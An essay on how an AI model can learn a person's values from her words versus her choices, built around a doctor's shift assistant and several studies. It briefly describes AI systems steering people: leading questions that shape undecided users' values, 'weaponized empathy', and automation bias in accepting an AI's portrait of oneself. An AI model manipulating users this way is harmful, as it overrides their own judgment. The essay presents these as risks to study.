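Each subject first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Two of the pairs were easy, for example because one lottery was plainly better. Five were hard, with closer average payoffs or no obvious rule of thumb. The other six came from research on choices that violate the standard economic theory of risk. Subjects then spent at least a minute writing instructions for an AI that would later choose lotteries for them, and they could look back at their own choices as they wrote. Finally, they chose from 13 new but similar pairs. They had good reason to write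 careful instructions, because their bonus could depend on a lottery that the AI picked for them. But Ellis and Huang didn't tell subjects that the second set of choices would be used to score the AI, so subjects had no reason to make those choices fit their instructions.

For each subject, the researchers used two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, one of the leading AI models at the time. One copy received the subject's first 13 choices, the other received the written instructions, and both predicted the subject's second set of choices. The researchers also tested the AI with no information about the subject, and with a description Claude had written from the first 13 choices.

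| What the AI had to go on | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the subject | 65% |
| The subject's written instructions | 71% |
| Claude's description of the subject's choices | 73% |
| The subject's 13 choices | 74% |

The AI scored three percentage points higher with people's choices than with their instructions. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it amounts to less than half a lottery per person. The AI scored 65% with no information, and the gains over that baseline are more revealing: six points from the instructions and nine from the choices.

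Two of the 13 choices were enough for the AI to do as well as it did with the instructions, if they came from the hard pairs or from the six that test the standard theory. With two easy choices it reached only 68%, presumably because nearly everyone answers the easy questions the same way.

Results varied widely around these averages. The choices worked better for 46% of subjects and the instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. The advantage of choices was greatest among people who often violated the standard theory. To take an example with made-up amounts, many people prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but also prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with every probability divided by four, so under the theory they should choose the same prize both times. Among subjects who never showed such a pattern, the two methods did about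 equally well. With each additional instance, the AI's accuracy fell by 4.1 points when it used the instructions and by 2.6 when it used the choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people's preferences have more parts and so are harder to describe.

Subjects also had to decide whether an AI acting for them should use their instructions or their choices. Excluding ties, 56% picked the method that did better, which is not reliably different from chance. Most (82%) picked the method they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the problem was their expectations. On average, those who relied on their instructions thought the instructions were more accurate, when in fact their choices were. Those who relied on their choices were right that these were more accurate, but greatly overestimated the difference. This suggests that people are poor judges of how well their own descriptions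 fit them, though the test was harsh. With 13 questions, one method could beat the other by a single lottery, which nobody could have foreseen.

The researchers repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and got similar results. The models differed when they had both a person's written instructions and their choices, and these pointed to different lotteries. Claude followed the instructions in 67% of these cases, and GPT-5.4 in 49%. Two assistants with the same information about Ana could therefore treat her differently.

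### Knowing a preference without being able to describe it

Ellis and Huang conclude that the gap largely reflects people's difficulty in putting their preferences into words. Claude's descriptions did almost as well as the choices, so words can convey the information. People's own instructions averaged 239 characters, while Claude's averaged 1,546. The words "highest" and "chance" were five times as common in people's instructions, and "expected" and "value" were seven times as common in Claude's.

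Someone who can't describe a preference may still know it. Most people can recognise a friend's walk but couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to pick the friend out of a crowd. Similarly, Ana might see at once which of two rotas she would rather work, yet be unable to write a rule that gives the right answer for every rota. The rule "no Saturdays", for example, would exclude a Saturday shift she would gladly work with an old friend. She may know her preferences well enough to choose between rotas even though her rule summarises them poorly.

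However, the experiment doesn't prove that the subjects had this kind of knowledge. Claude wrote its descriptions by looking for patterns in their choices, and some subjects may never have noticed those patterns. But another result supports the researchers' explanation. GPT-5.4 also wrote descriptions from the subjects' choices, and these did no better than people's own instructions. GPT-5.4 had all the evidence, so its descriptions fell short at least partly because it didn't summarise that evidence well.

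Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found a further reason not to infer that people don't know what they value when their words and choices don't match. They used a public dataset in which 1,396 people said how much they cared about seven qualities in an AI's answers, such as factual accuracy and creativity, and then rated 29,347 answers. When the researchers measured these qualities from features of the text, people who prioritised a quality didn't favour answers that scored higher on it. But they favoured answers from models that *other* participants saw as strong on that quality. So at least part of the mismatch came from how the researchers measured the qualities.

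Specific requests were more informative than general priorities. People who asked for shorter answers in their comments gave length less weight when they rated answers, even in later conversations. General terms can also hide disagreements. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed instructions that 1,500 people in the same dataset had written for an AI, and found that 49% asked for truthfulness. Some of them meant that the AI should cite sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views. Similarly, an AI that knew only that Ana wanted "balance" would not know what she meant by it.

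We can learn more about preferences than about values from the lottery experiment. In Frankfurt's terms, a woman may prefer a guaranteed $30 to a gamble without caring about that preference. Two choices were probably so informative because the new lotteries closely resembled the old ones and people differed largely in their attitude to risk. It is hard to think of two shifts that would show nearly as much about how Ana ranks her family and her work.

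The scoring also treated people's words purely as predictions. Suppose a subject decided that she had been too timid and told the AI to take more risks, but then lost her nerve in the second set of lotteries. Ellis and Huang would count her instructions as inaccurate, though she may have been stating a decision rather than predicting her choices. They acknowledge that when words and choices conflict in this way, the person's true preferences may be unclear.

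### One pattern of behaviour, opposite goals

An AI could predict everything Ana does and still not know what she wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed this by treating behaviour as the result of two things an observer can't see. One is a *reward function*, which scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it. The other is a *planner*, the person's way of turning wants into actions, including their biases and weaknesses. If *R* is the reward function and *p* the planner, the person's behaviour is *p*(*R*). An observer who sees only the behaviour can't tell which planner and reward function produced it, much as someone who knows only that two numbers add up to ten can't tell what they are.

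Suppose Ana always takes a Saturday shift when the hospital rings to ask her, but never signs up for one when it only posts a list. At least four explanations fit this behaviour perfectly.

| What Ana wants | How she turns wants into actions |
|---|---|
| To be at home (home +1, work −1) | She does what she wants, but gives in when someone asks her for something |
| To be at work (home −1, work +1) | She does the opposite of what she wants, but gives in when someone asks her for something |
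| To work when the phone rings and be at home otherwise (+1 for doing so, −1 for not) | She always does what she wants |
| Neither (home 0, work 0) | She works when the phone rings and stays at home otherwise, whatever she wants |

If the first explanation is true, the assistant should turn the hospital down when it rings, and if the second is true, it should sign her up from every list. Watching her for longer wouldn't show which is true. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour. One such planner ignores the person's wants and produces the same behaviour regardless. They add, using an earlier theorem, that whatever an AI in this position does, its conduct is at least half as bad as the worst possible when judged by some goal it can't rule out.

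Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't rule out ridiculous ones like the second. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it. The second explanation is just the first with the signs reversed in both columns, so its program is hardly any longer. The last two are among the simplest, because a program can construct them directly from Ana's behaviour without describing her weaknesses. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that a realistic account of a person would be more complex, because it would have to include the strength of each bias in each situation. The result assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which any chosen explanation was short.

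People dismiss the second explanation because they assume that hardly anyone does the opposite of what she wants, and that many people find it hard to refuse a request. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and argue that nobody could learn them from behaviour alone. Psychologists need them too. If they treat a doctor's response to a posted list as better evidence of her priorities than her response to a phone call, they assume that only the call distorts her choice. Developers often assume instead that people make random mistakes but choose better options more often than worse ones. That assumption fails if Ana makes the same mistake every time the phone rings, because the AI will conclude that she wants to work.

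Ana could tell the assistant, "I'd rather be at home, but I can't say no on the phone." This would help a great deal, but only because we normally assume that people are sincere and know something about themselves. To an AI that made no such assumption, her words would be one more piece of behaviour to explain. Both words and choices need interpreting, so the theorem is not an argument for trusting words over choices. It also doesn't conflict with Ellis and Huang's findings. All four explanations predict that Ana will take the shift the next time the hospital rings, so an AI can forecast her choices without knowing which explanation is correct. It needs to know which is correct only if it is going to help her do something she doesn't already do.

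### What people click on and what they ask for

Social media companies have often relied on something like the third explanation, treating people's engagement with a post as a sign that they want to see it. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on Twitter in February 2023. At the time, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes.

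The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected, through a browser extension, the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of them. For comparison, they collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and said for each tweet whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the other set, by 0.18 standard deviations. The tweets the algorithm selected were also angrier and more hostile to the other political side, and they left people feeling worse about that side. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so for political tweets, time spent and stated preferences conflicted.

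Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences by choosing for each person the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that they had said they most wanted. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, almost entirely because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the person's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, so what people say they want can be one-sided too. But with so few tweets to choose from, there may have been few civil ones from the other side, and the study couldn't show how people would react to such a feed over several months.

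The question "Do you want to be shown tweets like this?" measures a preference about a tweet, and a person might say no to all twenty and still value hearing from opponents. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their values directly, using Schwartz's scale, and compared the answers with the values expressed in posts. Users' values had an average correlation of 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, but a correlation of −0.15 with those the algorithm promoted. When the study was repeated, the correlation with the values the algorithm promoted was again negative for Democrats but slightly positive for Republicans.

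The match also depended on how people engaged with posts. Those they liked or reposted fitted their values fairly well, but those they replied to hardly fitted them at all. X's algorithm has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to posts to argue with them, and that the algorithm then shows them more of the same. They haven't tested this explanation, and their data on likes, reposts and replies came from only 149 people. But it fits what we would expect, since people usually think about whom to follow and often reply in anger. Ana's assistant might similarly learn more from the holidays she books months ahead than from what she says when the hospital rings at seven in the morning.

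Learning from behaviour is also risky because the system can change the behaviour it learns from. Franklin and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which recommendations influence what people do, which then shapes both their preferences and the next recommendations. If the assistant accepted every Saturday shift because Ana always had, she might make more friends at work and grow less used to weekends at home. Its record of her choices would then look more and more like proof that it was right to accept the shifts.

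### When preferences stand in for values

Much of the research on making AI follow human values has in practice studied preferences. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on the subject from 2016 to 2024. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, and that 82% used preferences as a proxy for them. Only 9% based values on principles. Typically, researchers had people or other AI models choose between two answers, then treated the choices as a measure of human values. Smart and colleagues trace this practice to the economic theory of revealed preference, which holds that an observer can infer a person's goals from what she does.

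The way they selected papers probably raised the second figure. They began with four influential papers, three of which have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles, and considered only work that cited them. They then sorted 576 such papers by number of citations and kept 94 that dealt centrally with values. A search that began with philosophers' work on AI would presumably have found more about principles. The first figure depends more on the reviewers' judgment. They agreed on whether a paper defined values in only 75% of cases, compared with 86% for whether it relied on preferences or principles. But McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) searched a general database for their review of 172 papers, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, and also report that definitions of value alignment are often shallow or missing.

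*A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a digital assistant that answers a teacher's email. A student asks for an extension after a family emergency. The teacher values consistency and has refused such requests before, so the assistant politely refuses. But the teacher would have granted this one, because in a case this serious, care for the student outweighs the rule. The assistant had an accurate record of the teacher's choices but didn't know which values lay behind them. Ana's assistant could make the same mistake if it learned that she always says yes when the ward is short of staff, and then accepted a shift on the night of her daughter's concert.

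## How far an AI should defer to what people say they value

Suppose Ana tells the shift assistant that her family comes first. The assistant has ten years of rotas showing that she usually works when the hospital asks, and the hospital has just offered her another Saturday. Her statement could be one piece of evidence about what she values, which the assistant weighs against the rotas. It could be a commitment that only she may revise, in which case the assistant has to decline the shift. Or it could be her first attempt to say what she values, which the assistant should help her improve by asking about her reasons.

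Each of these answers seems to fit a different view of self-knowledge. But Cassam, Moran and the others were writing about how people know themselves. Getting from their views to a rule for an AI takes a further step, which they might not accept.

### Her statement as evidence

If Ana's statement is evidence, the assistant should trust it only as far as such statements are usually accurate. People misjudge their values often enough that taking their word would serve some of them badly. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, people's past choices predicted their later ones slightly better than their instructions did. An assistant that used both Ana's statements and her choices could also avoid holding her to something she said carelessly.

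Cassam's inferentialism supports this answer by extension. If Ana learns what she values by interpreting evidence, what she says she values is a conclusion from that evidence, and an assistant with better records might reach a better one. But the assistant has only the rotas, while Ana remembers how she felt in the car park, so an inferentialist should still want it to ask her.

An AI also has to interpret what Ana does. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that when someone puts their career ahead of their relationships, their choices look the same whether they are ambitious or giving in to social pressure. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests that an AI should assume people use their limited time and attention reasonably, and should therefore give more weight to choices they have thought about for longer.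 A family holiday that Ana spent an evening planning would then count for more than a shift she accepted in ten seconds on the phone. Assuming this would help rule out the absurd explanations of behaviour that Armstrong and Mindermann described, though it is another assumption that her behaviour alone can't confirm.

This answer is risky because a statement treated only as evidence can be replaced by better evidence. Smart and colleagues found that some alignment researchers already treat people as unreliable sources of information about their own preferences, and that some use simulated people instead. An assistant that could predict Ana's answers would have little reason to ask her anything. Since it would also accept her shifts for her, it might never find out that she had changed her mind.

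### Her statement as a commitment

If Ana's statement is a commitment, the assistant should decline the Saturday shift even if it predicts that she would have said yes. Similarly, a lawyer may be sure that a client will regret turning down a settlement, and may say so, but can't accept it on the client's behalf.

One answer, which draws on Moran, is that Ana gets to decide what she will put first from now on, and an assistant that acted on a forecast of her choice would be deciding for her. But Moran was explaining what a person does when she speaks for her own attitudes. We would need another argument, probably a moral one, to show that anyone else has to act on what she says.

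Zhi-Xuan and colleagues supply part of that argument by criticising AI developers who equate values with preferences. In the economist's sense, a preference is only a ranking of options. It leaves out the person's reasons for the ranking, so it gives little guidance about options she hasn't faced. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people construct their preferences from their reasons and values, and propose modelling a decision in three stages. For Ana's Saturday, they would be:

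1. She evaluates working and staying at home separately by each thing she cares about, such as her patients' safety and her children's company.
2. She tries to weigh these evaluations against one another and reach an overall ranking.
3. She chooses in the light of that ranking.

Sometimes weighing two options doesn't produce a ranking. A system that gives each option a single score can't represent this, because one score must be higher or the two must be equal. Ana may find neither option better and still not think them equally good. If she thought they were equal, slightly higher pay for the shift would be enough to make her choose it, but it might not be. Her ranking can't be inferred from her rotas if she doesn't have one. For choices like this, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assistant would help her make an informed choice and take no view on which option is best.

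*Knowing What You Value* argues that an AI should meet the standards appropriate to its role, rather than do whatever people tell it, and that a good assistant recognises that a person's values can take priority over her immediate requests. This raises a problem for treating statements as binding. Suppose the hospital rings at seven in the morning and Ana tells the assistant to accept. She may be revising her commitment or breaking it, and the rule that only she may revise it doesn't help the assistant tell which. She could reduce the problem by telling the assistant beforehand to wait an hour before acting on any change.

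Many statements are also too casual to bind anyone. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed instructions for an AI from 1,500 people, who wrote about 40 words each in a survey of some 20 questions that typically took 13 minutes. They regard these answers as whatever first came to mind. Ana may have given no more thought to "My family comes first", and her words leave open whether she would work if the ward had no other doctor.

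### Her statement as a first attempt

*Full-Stack Alignment* proposes a way to learn more from such a statement. Edelman and colleagues object both to inferring values from choices and to storing them as plain text. A system that has only the words "family values" can't distinguish a slogan from the concern behind it. After a long conversation, it may also mistake suggestions a person merely accepted for her own values. They call for "thick models of value", which build in some account of what a value is. On one such account, a value is something a person attends to when making a meaningful choice, and not merely as a means to something else. Acquiring wealth wouldn't normally count, because people usually want it for the sake of other things.

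Researchers have tried this in interviews where a language model asked people how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some people initially wanted it to tell her not to, in line with the Bible. When they reflected on what they would pay attention to in choosing a response, they mentioned whether she could talk to trusted mentors with more life experience, and whether she could connect the choice to her own faith and conscience. Participants then judged which values were wiser to follow in a given situation. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

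An assistant that used this method would ask Ana what she looks for when she decides whether to work a Saturday. She might say she considers whether the ward would be unsafe without her, and whether the children have something they want her to see. That answer is much more useful than "My family comes first", because the assistant could use it to decline an ordinary shift and accept one in an emergency.

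The views that combine deciding with finding out seem to support this answer, again by extension. To reply, Ana has to notice how the choice strikes her, as Ashwell and Webber recommend. She may also ask whether she should go on choosing that way, a question Moran would want her to settle. The answer therefore requires that people can change their values as well as discover them. Smart and colleagues report that 53% of the alignment papers they reviewed treated values as static, but this figure is shaky because the reviewers agreed on that question only 51% of the time. If Ana's values were static, she could improve her statement only by making it more accurate, not by changing her mind.

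Asking people for reasons can also mislead them. The women in Wilson's poster experiment seem to have talked themselves into opinions that were easy to put into words. It may be safer to ask what Ana attends to than why she feels as she does, but the 89% figure doesn't show this, because it measures whether people thought the process was fair, not whether they still held the values a month later or acted on them. Martin, the executive in Helm's story, could also give an admirable list of things to attend to when he plays with his children, even if playing with them bores him.

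It is also unclear what makes a new statement better than the old one. Edelman and colleagues suggest that a value may improve on another by correcting an error or omission in it, or by explaining when each of two conflicting values should take priority. For instance, honesty and tact can both be ways of respecting the person one is talking to. Ana might similarly say that she values being there for people who depend on her. This statement explains why both her children and her patients matter to her, but the assistant would be wrong to call it progress if it only made the conflict between the two harder to see.

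### An AI's portrait of people's values

An assistant that keeps records can not only ask people questions but also tell them what it thinks they value. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, studied how people respond to being told. They recruited 20 people in their twenties through personal and professional networks. Over several weeks, each participant chatted with Day, a chatbot that ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and was instructed to talk like a good friend. The instructions didn't mention values. Participants sent it 159 messages on average and completed Schwartz's 57-question values questionnaire.

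An AI then answered the same 57 questions on each person's behalf, using only the chats, and explained every answer. In a long interview, participants explored a map of the topics they had discussed and rated answers that the AI had written in their voice. They also compared a chart of their own questionnaire scores with a chart of the scores from the AI's answers, at first without knowing which was which.

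The AI's answers matched people's own exactly 30% of the time, and came within one point on the six-point scale 64% of the time. These percentages are less impressive than they sound, because two people who chose ratings at random would match 17% of the time and come within a point 44% of the time. Yun and colleagues describe the overall agreement as moderate, with a correlation of about 0.58. They also used a measure on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the freedom to develop one's own ideas, the AI came within a point 75% of the time but scored only 0.01 on this measure, presumably because most people gave similar ratings. It scored 0.41 for achievement and 0.33 for caring about the people close to you, the values most relevant to Ana.

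Fifteen of the 20 participants preferred the chart of their own answers and five preferred the AI's. Some of the five had found fault with their own answers. One realised that she had misread several questions. Another said that Korean respondents like her tend to choose the middle of the scale.

Other participants disputed the portrait, often with good reason. The AI scored one man low on valuing wealth, partly because he had mentioned eating a cheap kebab. A business analyst had told Day that she existed as if she were embarrassed to exist. The AI concluded that avoiding shame was very important to her, but she replied that she didn't really care what other people thought of her. A man who enjoyed provoking interesting reactions from Day objected that this didn't mean he wanted power over people. In each case the AI based its conclusion on something the person had said, but the person knew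 more about what it meant.

Two participants accepted the AI's view in different ways. A historian had rated caring for nature as important to her, while the AI had rated it as unimportant to her. She answered that she did care about nature a lot but wasn't doing much for the cause. This distinction between her value and her conduct made sense of both ratings.

A PhD student said it was important to him that his country be secure and stable. The AI disagreed because he had never talked about it. When he read the AI's explanation, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." But he had little reason to raise national security with a chatbot acting as his friend. People may also think about their country's stability only when something threatens it, just as Marcel didn't notice his love for Albertine until she left. Yun and colleagues treat the student's response as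 a case of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and warn that a smooth explanation can lead people to accept a stance they don't hold.

The form of the explanations may have made this more likely. The AI wrote them in the first person, as if the participant were speaking, and often imitated the participant's style. An explanation such as "That's so me" sounds like an avowal, but the AI was only attributing an attitude to the student, based on evidence.

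The researchers compared the AI's answers only with what people said about themselves, so the study can't show how often people who changed their minds were talked into something false rather than correcting a mistake. It also had no comparison group that saw the portrait without the explanations. A later paper, *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026), reports that several participants noticed the bias in themselves while it was happening, so knowing about the risk may not protect people much.

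People don't always give in, however. In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026), people compared an AI's ratings of their traits at work with their own ratings, and in 99 of 411 evaluations they looked for a middle ground. One participant accepted that the AI had correctly described how they behaved in meetings, but thought the rating should be lower because behaving that way made them uncomfortable, which the AI couldn't see.

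### Why asking about values can change them

Even without a portrait to show her, the assistant could influence Ana by asking what she values. If Baker is right, her answer may help settle a priority that was unsettled before. McGeer would add that people try to live up to what they have said. So a question can affect which value Ana forms, because it directs her attention to some considerations and leads her to give an answer she may then try to live by.

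Suppose 100 doctors use the assistant. Thirty clearly put family first, 30 clearly put work first, and 40 have no settled priority. If the assistant asks the doctors whether they want help protecting their family time, the undecided ones may say yes, and 70 will then appear to put family first. If it instead remarks that their work obviously means a great deal to them and asks whether that's right, the undecided ones may agree, and only 30 will appear to put family first. If the undecided doctors then live by whatever they said, all 100 statements will look accurate a year later, whichever question the assistant asked.

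These numbers are invented, but they show why later accuracy is a poor test of whether an AI has discovered someone's values. A better test is for developers to vary the wording at random and see how many answers change. They should also consider who benefits from the wording, since a hospital that provides the assistant and needs to fill shifts might prefer the question about work. Yun and colleagues use the term "weaponized empathy" for an AI that uses its apparent understanding of people to steer them.

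Influence of this kind isn't always wrong. A friend who asks Martin what his children enjoyed about Saturday may help him come to care about their football. But such influence makes it harder to say what an AI should aim for. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that if people were only learning about desires they already had, an AI could aim for what they would want with better information. When someone's values really change, the new values may be no better informed than the old ones, so the AI can't use that standard to choose which to serve.

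In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, an AI made by Anthropic, where some of them work. They hold that people must discover their own values, and that an AI that substitutes its judgments for theirs risks disempowering them. Severe risks of distorting people's beliefs, value judgments or actions appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but were more common in conversations about matters such as relationships. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, because they usually couldn't see what users valued or did afterwards. Some users, however, had sent messages the AI wrote and later regretted it, making remarks such as "it wasn't me".

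Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe risks. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a conflict between what people like now and what is good for them later, or a lasting wish to defer to someone. In either case, Ana's approval of a conversation wouldn't show that the assistant had left her free to make up her own mind. Edelman and colleagues list how to tell moral help from subtle manipulation as an unsolved problem.

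### What Ana's assistant should do

The three answers would have the assistant handle Ana's extra shifts differently.

| How it treats her statement | What it asks | Whether it mentions the mismatch | Who settles the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| As evidence | "Would you have taken these shifts if nobody had phoned?" | Yes, if her reply would improve its estimate | The assistant, by weighing her reply with the rotas |
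| As a commitment | "Do you still want me to decline Saturdays?" | Only to offer help in keeping the commitment | Ana, whatever the rotas suggest |
| As a first attempt | "What do you look for when you decide about a Saturday?" | Yes, as something for her to think about | Ana, once she has considered her reasons |

No single row fits everything Ana said. The assistant can rely on its own count of the Saturdays she worked, but it should ask her how they felt and let her decide what comes first from now on. Her partner and the hospital both have an interest in that decision, but neither should be able to use her assistant to make it for her.

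The assistant should mention the mismatch. Quietly accepting shifts based on the rotas would overrule Ana without giving her a chance to answer, and if it quietly declined them, she wouldn't learn of a pattern she might want to know about. But it should first ask for her own view, before she sees any figures. Yun and colleagues recommend this kind of friction, along with showing people the evidence for a conclusion, the reasons against it and how uncertain it is.

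The AI could then say, "You told me your family comes first. You've worked 18 of the last 26 Saturdays, and 15 of those followed a phone call. Is that how you want it?" It shouldn't add that she seems to care more about work, because she may have needed the money or found it hard to refuse. It should raise the subject on a quiet evening, not while the hospital is waiting for an answer or after a night shift. It shouldn't raise it again unless something changes, since a weekly reminder would pressure her. The hospital also shouldn't have access to anything she tells the AI about her values. Seventeen of the 20 people in Yun's study were worried about companies building profiles of people's values.

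Until Ana replies, the assistant should follow the last instruction she gave after thinking about it, and decline the shift. If it isn't sure whether an emergency on the ward is an exception, it should ask her.

Her reply may show that there was no conflict. If she says she is working Saturdays until June to pay for her son's treatment, the assistant should accept the shifts until June. If she says she can't refuse anyone on the phone, it can take the calls for her. If she asks what it thinks, it can say which explanations fit the rotas and what they leave out.

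The hardest reply to handle would be "Perhaps work does matter more to me." Ana may be right, or she may only be agreeing with a record she has just been shown, like the student who decided that he didn't care about his country's security. The assistant shouldn't start accepting every Saturday shift because of that remark. It should ask her again in a week or two, without repeating the figures, and accept the shifts if she still thinks so and wants them.
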